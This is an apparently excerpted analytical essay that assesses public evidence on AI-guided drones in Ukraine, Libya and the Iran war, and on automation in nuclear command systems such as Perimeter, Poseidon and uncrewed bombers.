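Tests before a war can measure every step in this chain, including how often the detector is right on a set of images, how long the tracker follows a vehicle before losing it, and how many reviewers a swarm needs. But they can't show how well the system will work against an opponent who is trying to win. He will change his camouflage after the first attacks, jam frequencies that nobody jammed in the exercise, and park launchers beside hospitals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of gaps between exercises and combat, and they fear that states will look for conflicts in which to test their weapons because peacetime trials leave so much uncertain.

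The wartime torpedoes were well engineered. Bell Telephone Laboratories alone ran 192 trials in the water with its experimental models of the Mk 24 between April and October 1942. American submarines later received a version for use against escort ships and fired 106 of them in combat, of which 33 hit. That 31% hit rate depended on the torpedo's microphones and rudders, but also on how the escorts manoeuvred, how noisy the sea was, and how good a shot each captain waited for.

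## AI-guided weapons in combat: Ukraine, Iran and earlier claims

The US Navy could calculate a 31% hit rate for its torpedo because it had counts of shots and hits. No independent body has published comparable counts for AI-guided weapons. The public evidence is mostly wreckage, video, and statements from armies and manufacturers that have a stake in how effective the weapons appear.

### The disputed case in Libya

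The first well-known claim that an autonomous weapon had attacked people came from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya. In a 2021 report, the panel wrote that forces allied with the Tripoli government had used loitering munitions in 2020 against retreating troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. The panel named the Turkish Kargu-2 and described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

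The panel made a claim about what the Kargu-2 could do. It did not say that one had killed anyone or explain how it knew which mode the drones were in. Many news outlets nevertheless took the claim to mean that a drone had killed someone by its own decision. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve an attack.

### Why jamming made terminal guidance attractive

In Ukraine, both armies jam radio signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Jamming is usually worst at the end of the flight, when the drone is farther from its pilot and closer to any jammer that protects the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the pilot is 10 kilometres away and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres away, the jammer's signal arrives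 about 400 times stronger.

Russia's first large-scale answer to jamming was to control drones through a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. But the cable is heavy, so the drone carries less explosive and can't fly for as long. Russia also began using mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Terminal guidance avoids the cable's weight and needs no signal once the pilot has marked a target.

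The Russian Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood, uses very simple target-tracking software. According to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by Bondar (2026) for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the operator locks onto a target, and the software then follows a moving object that contrasts with its background. The software can't distinguish a tank from a tractor because it doesn't classify the object it is following.

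Volunteers first built Molniya drones in garages, and the state paid to expand production once they had proved useful. The basic model reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. Russian forces reportedly launched around 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 and only 400 Lancets. All the mass-produced versions have basic AI functions, according to Bondar, so this kind of autonomy is already routine.

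Ukraine has relied more on modules that fit onto existing drones. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells one from $150 that keeps a drone locked on its target. The company says the module adds 10% to 20% to the cost of a drone and makes hits two to five times as frequent. If a $1,000 drone hits 20% of the time, each hit costs $5,000 in drones. Using the company's least favorable figures, the drone would cost $1,200 and hit 40% of the time, so each hit would cost $3,000. A fivefold increase is possible only where at most 20% of drones hit before, probably because of heavy jamming or inexperienced pilots.

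The Bumblebee automates more of the flight. UNIAN's *Ми створили монстра* ("We created a monster"), which summarises New York Times reporting, says such drones now automate take-off, navigation to the attack area, target recognition and pursuit up to the final strike. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by the spring of 2025, and pilots say they have flown thousands since. Russian technical intelligence examined a damaged one and found the faults it expected of a prototype, but predicted that the technology would prove effective and spread.

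Autonomy also protects drone operators, whom both armies now hunt, because a drone with no control link does not give away its operator's position. Armies therefore have a reason to remove the link even where jamming is weak, but without it the operator can no longer choose a target from live video.

### Counting successful strikes

According to Hindustan Times, Ukraine's defence ministry claimed in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold during the year. The increase is weak evidence of how well the guidance works, because Ukraine may also have flown more AI-guided drones. If it flew more than ten times as many, their success rate fell.

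That month, the ministry also ran tests in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock onto it and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 500 metres in about 17 seconds, which is long enough for a vehicle to turn or reach trees, so the test is reasonably demanding for a tracker. It tests terminal guidance, and the ministry says a person decides whether to use the technology.

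Ukraine checks its combat claims. Kurir's *UKRAJINA OBORILA REKORD, VIŠE OD 11.000 UDARA ZA MESEC DANA* (2026) describes how this works in ePoints, a programme that tracks what each unit has hit. Units save video of every result in the army's battle-management system, and Brave1, the country's defence innovation cluster, then verifies it. In September 2026 the programme recorded 33,087 confirmed strikes on Russian personnel by all kinds of weapon. Video is good evidence that a drone hit something, but it may not show whether a pilot or a tracker was steering.

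Experts can sometimes tell from a drone's flight path whether a human or AI was guiding it. ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet, published footage of one hitting a fast Ukrainian naval drone, the Magura V7, and recent reports have credited upgraded Lancets with better automatic guidance in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked like a human operator's. But a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature called "Ira" for the last part of an attack. Both accounts could be true of different flights, so not every Lancet strike should be counted as an AI strike.

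Videos and wreckage don't give a fair sample of drone attacks. Armies publish the videos in which the drone hits, while investigators learn most from drones that crashed or failed to explode, because a successful attack destroys much of the evidence. Outsiders can't calculate an error rate without a list of launches, including drones that vanished, that records each drone's intended target and what it actually hit. Russia and Ukraine may keep such lists.

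### The V2U

The V2U is the Russian drone with the longest public record of apparently choosing its own targets. Ukraine's military intelligence described it in June 2025, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). The agency said that Russian forces were using the drone on the Sumy front, in the north-east, and that its key feature was that it could search for and select targets by itself. Its computer is built around a Jetson Orin, a small module that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and other machines that process images on board.

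The strike version carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and has a range of 40 to 60 kilometres, according to Bondar. Drones that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile network modems, so an operator could have stayed in contact. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communications, so nobody could redirect them or call them off after launch.

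The V2U's onboard computer and software are stronger evidence that software chooses the target than its missing modem, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates doesn't need a modem either. The V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a version of the single-pass detector described earlier. Bondar also writes that the drone recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion instead of by semantic class. This is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which normally outputs a labelled class. The recognition method affects what the drone would mistake for a target.

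Six or seven V2Us may fly together at staggered heights, with distinctive markings painted on their wings. Bondar infers that their cameras read the markings so the drones can track one another without radio. In May 2025, seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting a gathering of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. Bondar treats this as group decision-making, but a person may have ordered the change, because the drones intercepted in the following two months still had modems.

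Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, and that it has kept refining the V2U despite civilian casualties. The evidence supports little more than that. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted much more elaborate swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has used them in combat.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small drones flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. The station was 14 kilometres from the front, and none of the drones was transmitting a radio signal. One missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksiy Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpiy, 48. Officials first reported two dead and nine injured, according to Outlook India (2026).

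The New York Times published an investigation of the strike on 24 August. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reports that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believe operators had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to that station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. Local air-defence officials said that Russia had been testing such drones in the city on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres.

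The investigators found that the drones carried cameras but had no antennas through which an operator could control them. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone would not show that a drone had chosen a target, because it could have been following a programmed route. The unencrypted Jetson Orin module was stronger evidence. Ukrainian officials said they could see the terrain images that the drone used to stay on course, and could tell from its code which types of object it had learned to recognise and attack, including propane tanks.

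Before the investigation appeared, TechRadar noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip was in the Molniya. Reporters from The New York Times have since photographed the modules inside two drones that failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that they were Jetson Orins. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The account of that drone's module and code relies on Ukrainian officials, and Russia has not publicly confirmed that it used autonomous targeting.

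Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the newspaper that this "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone with self-targeting AI killing civilians. Hindustan Times dropped the conditional and reported her as saying that it was the first such case. She also called the Nvidia module the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but that doesn't necessarily contradict her statement about the first killings, because casualties can include the injured.

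The public evidence doesn't explain the miss. The drone may have recognised the propane tanks but failed to steer around the building, or its detector may have mistaken something else for a tank. A better detector would have helped only in the second case. In either case, people had decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, where even an accurate hit on the tanks could have killed bystanders.

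### Who chose the target?

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) uses the stronger description in its headline. Hindustan Times writes that the operators sent the drone to an area "without designating a target", which goes further than the investigation it relies on. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls the targeting system autonomous but also reports that operators directed the drone towards a specific place.

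In an article republished by Salon, Amy McAuliffe, a weapons specialist at the University of Notre Dame, calls the strike "a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting" than the V2U's. She says people selected the petrol station as the target area and software picked only the final aim point.

The disagreement depends largely on what counts as the target. If the target was the station, the software did something like what upgraded Lancets reportedly do, which is steer for a weak point on a vehicle an operator has chosen. Few people would call a Lancet fully autonomous for doing that. If the target was a propane tank, no person selected the particular tank, so the drone fits both the Red Cross and Pentagon definitions of an autonomous weapon.

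It would help to know what the drone would have done if the station had no tanks. It might have flown into the middle of the station, using recognition only to improve its aim. Or it might have kept searching and attacked a tank behind a nearby house, which would clearly be autonomous target selection. The code might show which it would have done, for instance if it limits the search area.

On the evidence so far, it seems fair to call the last step of the attack "autonomous", but an exaggeration to call the whole attack "fully autonomous". The operators chose the place and, through the drone's training, the type of object to hit. The drone then chose the particular object, and nobody could review that choice. With the standard Molniya, the pilot marks the object and the drone follows it. The two versions can look identical, so an inspector might need to recover readable software from the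 wreckage to tell them apart, which would make it hard to enforce a ban on only one of them.

### Ukraine's own tests, and how common full autonomy is

Ukraine may have used autonomous drones against people two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that ten quadcopters, instructed to destroy everything they encountered, flew towards the front near Bakhmut and killed two Russian soldiers. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer confirmed the test, but Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

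McAuliffe doubts the claim because other reports describe the drones as preprogrammed, so they may not have selected targets at all. An order to attack everything in an area also requires much less recognition than an order to attack only soldiers. If the account is accurate, it is a clearer case than Zaporizhzhia of a machine choosing whom to kill, but the public evidence is weaker because it comes mainly from the manufacturer.

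In July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been removed as Ukraine's defence minister, said Ukraine had used a drone that chose its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in Russian-occupied Crimea. He said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. According to Meduza, nobody has reported deaths from the drone's attacks.

Ukraine's official rules require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. In June 2026, the defence ministry described new interceptor drones that can on their own carry out much of an attack on an incoming Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone. An operator still selects the Shahed and gives the command to engage. Russian officials also speak of human control, but they mean the ability to alter or deactivate a system or limit its types of target, and they don't insist that a person verify each target.

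Reports differ on how widely these weapons are used. Bondar describes fully autonomous weapons as already deployed on the battlefield. Meduza reports that both sides have so far used machine vision at scale only for the final stage, after an operator has chosen the target. McAuliffe says that reliable numbers are unavailable, but that drones with any AI functions for recognition, navigation or guidance seem to be a small percentage of the millions both sides have deployed. These accounts are largely compatible if terminal guidance is now common in some models and autonomous target selection is still being tested in combat. There is good physical evidence for the first condition. Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that investigates weapons, has found AI-enhanced systems in downed Russian drones, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

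### Maven and LUCAS in the war with Iran

The most prominent American AI in the 2026 US and Israeli war with Iran was the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system built by the company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. The system combines images and reports from many sources, marks possible targets and helps staff match them with weapons. A person still gives the order to attack, and most of the missiles and bombs used need no AI to reach their target coordinates.

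The campaign's claimed tempo was over 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 strikes in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The two figures are not quite comparable, because several strikes can hit one target.

The figures don't show how much of this speed came from Maven and how much from other factors. The number of available aircraft and missiles limits how many strikes are possible. Planners can also list fixed targets, such as air bases and radars, long before a war and then attack many of them at once. To measure Maven's contribution, one would need to know how many targets it found that staff would have missed, and how much time it saved on the rest.

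The tempo also does not prove that people barely checked the targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes about 167 hours, which a team with seven people on duty at all times could finish in a day. Whether ten minutes is enough depends on what the reviewers can see. It may be plenty for a bunker that analysts have studied for years, but a truck that software flagged that morning may need much longer.

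Israel's earlier use of AI raised similar questions. According to Hindustan Times, the magazine +972 and The Guardian reported that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems generate and rank targets for human approval. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and told The Guardian that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence. It says that analysts identify targets and authorised officers approve them. Both accounts include human approval, and the dispute is about where the names on the list came from and how carefully anyone examined them.

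American forces also used LUCAS, a one-way attack drone modelled on the Iranian Shahed. Each costs about $35,000, compared with more than $2.5 million for a Tomahawk, so the price of one Tomahawk would buy about 71 drones. A Tomahawk is much faster and carries a far larger warhead, so it is better against a hardened building. The drones, used in large numbers, are more useful for hitting many soft targets or making the defender use up interceptors.

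LUCAS has a low price mainly because it has a simple airframe, a small engine and a modest warhead. The price is not evidence of whether LUCAS recognised or selected anything in Iran. A drone flying to coordinates that a planner had entered could have drawn just as many interceptors.

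## How far automation has reached nuclear weapons

A ballistic missile receives no commands after launch. Its guidance computer steers it to a target planners chose beforehand, much as a simple attack drone flies to coordinates. Nuclear forces have depended on this kind of automation for decades, and also use it to detect attacks and transmit orders. Most of it follows fixed if-then rules that people wrote, so a nuclear force can be highly automated and contain very little modern AI. *A Stable Nuclear Future* predicted in 2019 that nuclear organisations would be slow to adopt machine learning, because they avoid risk and learned models can fail in unfamiliar situations or when someone deliberately tries to fool them.

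### Early warning

When an American satellite detects the heat of a missile launch, it alerts NORAD, the US-Canadian air-defence command in Colorado. Analysts there compare the alert with radar data and pass it to political and military leaders only if they believe it. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*, a study for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, contrast this with Russia, where an automatic warning goes to the leadership while a duty operator reports separately and can argue that it is a mistake. The American arrangement makes it easier to stop a false alarm early, but checking takes up some of the few minutes available.

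Machine learning may already have a small role in nuclear systems. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was helping to create an AI system called Pathfinder, which would combine data from military, commercial and government sensors. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should be on the loop for missile detection rather than in it, to take advantage of machines' speed.

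Hypersonic missiles will probably increase the demand for AI. They manoeuvre, and ground radars detect them late, so tracking them throughout their flight would take many more satellites and produce more data than people could process in time. A model could learn to predict where such a missile was heading, but developers have few real flights to train it on and would have to simulate much of the data.

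*A Stable Nuclear Future* reports that American officials worry most about false alarms from warning systems, while Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack, because they doubt that their sensors would detect a surprise strike in time. If both countries used identical detectors, China would therefore have reason to set a lower alarm threshold than the United States.

### Planning and advice

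By the early 1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program called VRYAN for judging the danger of nuclear war. The KGB, the country's main intelligence agency, developed it to compare Soviet and American strength and notify leaders when only a pre-emptive strike could stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that fitted what the leadership already believed. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future*, this created a feedback loop in which the leaders' fears shaped the data and the program's output reinforced those fears. Many leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them more inclined to trust the program's numbers.

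Peters (2026) argues for a modern forecasting model in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, a commentary from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In his example, American planners consider destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks in return, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input and make the decision themselves.

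Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use such models if they predict better than people do. That would be very hard to establish, because checking a 10% forecast takes many similar cases and nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. A model could do well on past conventional crises and still be badly wrong about the point at which China would use a nuclear weapon. A commander might also see a percentage as more precise than an adviser's "probably not", even with no better evidence behind it.

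AI can also reach nuclear planning indirectly. In 2014 Russia opened the National Defence Control Centre in Moscow, which collects information from many sources and advises senior officers on conventional and nuclear responses. Russia has since announced that an upgrade will add AI. In the United States, General John Hyten said in 2020 that the updated NC3 would exchange information with a new command network for conventional forces, which was widely expected to use AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that leaders may not realise that AI has shaped the intelligence they receive. He considers this danger less well understood than that of a machine launching missiles.

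### The launch order

In the early Soviet missile force, the General Staff sent launch orders over the military's general-purpose communication system, according to Podvig (2025). Later equipment was much faster. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, said in a 1992 interview that an order took 13 seconds to get from Moscow to every launch site (summarized in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995).

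In this case automation gave people more time to think, and Korobushin's other figures show why the seconds mattered. Satellites would detect an American attack about 30 minutes before the first impact, but the Soviet Union would not consider it confirmed until radar had measured the missiles' paths, about 14 minutes before impact. If the leaders then took 10 minutes to decide, and the missiles needed another minute to get ready, they would still have nearly three minutes to spare.

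In 1968, the US Strategic Air Command introduced an automated system for sending orders. A person had to start it, but it could then send the orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. *A Stable Nuclear Future* cites reports that either side could restore its wartime targets in 10 seconds, and that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would automatically revert to its wartime target. If so, changing the peacetime targets gives little protection against an accidental Russian launch.

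### Perimeter, the "Dead Hand"

Perimeter is a Soviet system, which Russia reportedly still maintains, for retaliating after a nuclear attack has killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Accounts of it differ. Korobushin's interview, *A Stable Nuclear Future* and Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, together give roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff activates the system by sending a radio bunker part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Korobushin said it is off at other times.
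2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, radiation, tremors and a jump in air pressure.
3. If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it can still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If it can't, and no order to halt arrives, the system waits for a set period. Accounts range from about 15 minutes to an hour.
5. Authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in an underground bunker.
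6. Special command rockets take off and fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the launch order.
7. The nuclear missiles receive the order and launch. Blair says that their local crews need not take part.

The most important disagreement is about the role of the duty officers. *A Stable Nuclear Future* describes them as humans in the loop who make the final decision. Blair writes that a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic. Korobushin said nobody needed to push a button. These accounts could all be true if officers are present but have orders to complete the launch once the conditions are met. Whether the officers are a safeguard depends on whether they could refuse, and how likely they would be to do so after feeling the ground shake and losing contact with Moscow.

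Other former officials said that the Soviet Union studied and perhaps developed a dead hand, but never put it into operation. They may have meant a fully automatic version. Sources also differ on the starting date. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, relaying a Wired interview with the former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich, gives 1985, while Hruby and Miller give 1986.

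Much of the evidence is testimony from people who worked on Soviet nuclear forces. Korobushin was well placed to know, but the record of his interview is a researcher's summary, based on notes of a conversation that lasted about an hour. It can't settle a question that depends on what he meant by "automatically". The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) made the study public 14 years after a contractor wrote it for the Pentagon.

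On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair, who interviewed Russian designers and operators of the system, explains that the first was a command rocket. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a test area in Kamchatka. The test is good evidence that a command rocket could launch a distant missile, but much weaker evidence about the sensors and the decision to retaliate, because the exercise could only simulate a nuclear attack.

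Former Soviet officers said that Perimeter was meant to influence their own leaders, which would explain why it was kept secret even though an enemy can't be deterred by a system he doesn't know about. A leader who receives an ambiguous warning may feel he has to launch before he loses his missiles. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate after his death, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. Perimeter may therefore have made a war started by a false warning less likely, while introducing another kind of accidental war.

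Requiring both explosions and a loss of communications makes a mistaken launch less likely, unless something other than an attack causes both. Hruby and Miller cite the risk researcher Anthony Barrett, who suggests that the system could mistake a meteorite strike for an American attack, or that terrorists could cut the communication lines. A large meteorite near Moscow might both look like an attack and cut communications. Leaving the system off in peacetime helps, but it would still be on in a crisis, when attacks on communications are more likely.

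A few sensor thresholds, a communications check and a timer would be enough to run the sequence without modern AI. Hruby and Miller mention media reports that the current version uses some AI, but nobody has confirmed them.

The United States has relied more on people. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, the country authorized some military commanders to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who teach in the US military, have argued for more automation. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made in advance, because leaders may soon have too little time to act. The retired admiral James Winnefeld made a more cautious proposal, in which the president would decide what to do while the missiles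 were in flight, but the military would carry out the order only after confirming several nuclear explosions and waiting some hours. This plan would also allow retaliation if the president died, but the decision would come from a person who knew about the particular crisis.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced two Russian weapons that can travel very long distances with nobody on board. Poseidon, also called Status-6, is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead. Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Putin presented Poseidon as a response to American missile defences, which Russia fears could stop the missiles it had left after an American first strike.

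Russia announced tests of the Burevestnik and the Poseidon in October 2025. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff, told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours, an average of roughly 930 kilometres an hour, which is plausible for a subsonic cruise missile. Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, but the distance is Russia's own figure. A few days later, Putin said that a submarine had launched a Poseidon, which had run on its own reactor for some time, but he gave no distance.

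These tests are evidence of long unattended travel, which does not require a machine to make decisions. Gerasimov said that Burevestnik completed all its assigned manoeuvres, but a missile can follow a planned route using inertial guidance and stored maps, as cruise missiles did in the 1980s. Hruby and Miller found no public details about Burevestnik's autonomous technology.

Only a little more is known about Poseidon. One Russian source suggested that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton disagrees and expects it to take simple, fairly direct routes for reliability. *A Stable Nuclear Future* found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could select its own target. Hruby and Miller think it probably has a preset detonation point, because its warhead is so large that it doesn't need to be precise.

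That reasoning works for a coastal city but not for an aircraft carrier, which Putin said the weapon could also attack. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, a Poseidon launched 100 nautical miles from a carrier would need about 86 minutes to arrive. A carrier travelling at 30 knots could by then have moved 43 nautical miles (80 kilometres) in any direction. To hit it, the torpedo would need either outside updates on the carrier's position, which are difficult to send underwater, or sensors and software that can find a ship. If Russia has given Poseidon any ability to recognise targets, it is most likely for this role.

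*A Stable Nuclear Future* calculates that a Poseidon torpedo would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour. Even if the torpedo's software is very simple, two governments could agree to stop fighting while it was still on its way, and Russia might be unable to call it back.

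### Bombers without a crew

The United States is building a new bomber, the B-21 Raider, to carry both conventional and nuclear weapons. Its designers reportedly planned for it to fly with or without a crew. A 2013 US Air Force report said that nuclear strike by remotely piloted aircraft "may not be technically feasible" without new safeguards, and that the Air Force might not consider it even then. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said that the plan was to have a crew in the B-21, and that he liked "the man in the loop" especially because of the bomber's nuclear role.

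Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that any autonomous missions would be non-nuclear and that all nuclear missions would be under human control. "Under human control" is a weaker promise than "with a crew", because a pilot on the ground could also control the aircraft. Rand's statement is clearer, but it described a plan and didn't bind his successors.

Russia has been more open to uncrewed bombers. In 2012 a Russian air force general said that the country could field one in the 2040s, but the remark is weak evidence of a funded programme.

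### Why a state might want uncrewed nuclear weapons

A country's main reason to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft would be fear of losing them in a first strike. Bombers are much harder to find in the air than on a runway, where they are easy to destroy, but their crews limit how long they can stay up. B-2 pilots have flown missions of up to 40 hours, while uncrewed aircraft have flown for 80 hours without refuelling. *A Stable Nuclear Future* also cites a record of 64 days with refuelling, but two men set it in 1958 by taking turns to fly a Cessna, so it is better evidence for the benefits of refuelling than for those of removing the crew.

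Autonomy could also help a weapon get through defences. A missile that detects interceptors and changes course, or a torpedo that avoids sonar, would be more likely to reach its target. It could do so even after the attack had destroyed the communications and satellites that a remote pilot needs. Hruby and Miller add that weapons that locate their targets more precisely might let a state keep fewer or smaller warheads.

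These advantages matter most to weaker states. The United States already has submarines that are very hard to find, so it would gain little from nuclear drones. A country with a few vulnerable missiles might accept a higher risk of accidents to be more certain of retaliating. *A Stable Nuclear Future* also suggests that a regime worried about a coup by its generals could automate its nuclear forces so that a handful of trusted people could control them.

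Confidence in retaliation could make such a state calmer in a crisis. But it can often get this confidence in other ways, such as more mobile launchers or better communications. For Russia, Poseidon adds little, since a torpedo can't reach missile fields or command centres far inland. The argument is stronger for a country whose enemy's important targets are mostly near the coast.

### Always and never

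Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and never work otherwise. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, considers it effectively impossible to satisfy both requirements completely. Extra locks and checks make an unauthorised launch less likely but can also block or delay an authorised one.

The designers of an uncrewed bomber can hardly avoid this conflict, because they have to decide what it does if it loses contact with its base while on patrol. If it flies home, an enemy can prevent its attack by jamming its radio, so it fails the "always" requirement. If it attacks, a broken antenna could start a nuclear war. It could circle and wait for the link to return, but if the link stayed down, it would run out of fuel with a nuclear weapon on board. A crew in the same position could try another radio, look for signs of war,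 or doubt an order that made no sense.

Operators launch an ordinary missile, which has no crew and can't be recalled, only after someone has decided to attack. An uncrewed bomber or drone can take off days before that decision, so its control system has to keep the weapon safe throughout the patrol as well as deliver it. Poseidon falls between the two, because Russia would probably launch it intending to attack but might want to change that decision during the following two days.

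An uncrewed weapon can also get lost. In 2011 an American RQ-170 stealth drone came down in Iran, and the Iranian government obtained its technology. If the drone had been carrying a nuclear weapon, Iran might have obtained that too. Even if the warhead's locks had prevented anyone from using it, the United States would have faced a crisis over how to get it back.

Hackers could also break in through the radio link or plant malicious software during maintenance, and nobody on board could disconnect the equipment. *A Stable Nuclear Future* describes a worse but less likely case, in which a third party takes over one country's weapon and uses it to start a war with another country. Cutting the radio link would remove one way in, but the weapon could then no longer be recalled.

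Hruby and Miller conclude that states should ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons, at least until the technology is better understood. The nuclear policy experts Jessica Cox and Heather Williams propose a narrower rule that would ban or limit those that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. Their rule addresses the more important danger, but a ban on full autonomy may be easier to verify. An inspector would struggle to confirm that a recall signal would work in the middle of the Atlantic, especially if the weapon's owner had reason to exaggerate its control over the weapon.

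The case against uncrewed patrols is stronger than the case for them, at least for a state that already has a secure second-strike capability. Most of the military benefit comes from endurance and manoeuvre, and neither requires a machine to choose a nuclear target. The arguments are more evenly balanced for a state without that capability, but such a state is also less likely to have the money and experience to make the weapon safe.

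### AI in nuclear forces in 2026

In 2026 Paul Scharre, who co-wrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, and Michael Depp told the online defence magazine War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on AI for general military planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said work was continuing within nuclear forces on projects such as AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. Cyber defence is a relatively safe place to start, since wrongly blocking a connection does much less harm than wrongly reporting an attack. But AI also gives hackers a new target, and blocking a genuine order would violate the "always" requirement.

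Shanahan wrote in 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. This is hard to reconcile with the cybersecurity work and the reports about Pathfinder, perhaps partly because writers define NC3 differently. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other systems feed information into them. Shanahan might treat a program that combines satellite data before it reaches NORAD as adjacent to NC3, while someone else would count it as part of early warning.

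Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command, control and communications because it will greatly improve early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with humans keeping authority. His statement of intent doesn't show which AI systems were already in use.

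AI is probably least controversial in work on the warhead. Shanahan expects it to be highly valuable for warhead design, safety and security, where scientists can check a model's suggestions over months. This is very different from putting a learned model inside the weapon, because software that helps an engineer find an ageing component does not help decide where or when the warhead explodes.

Less is known about Russia and China. Russia has Perimeter and the two nuclear-powered weapons, and its plans for AI at the Moscow command centre cover both conventional and nuclear operations. China is developing AI to advise commanders, and there are early signs that it might use AI for warning and targeting. Hruby and Miller note speculation that China's DF-ZF hypersonic glider is partly autonomous and able to carry a nuclear warhead, but Chinese officials had confirmed neither. In November 2024,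 China and the United States agreed that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons, but the agreement does not specify what software may do before a person decides.

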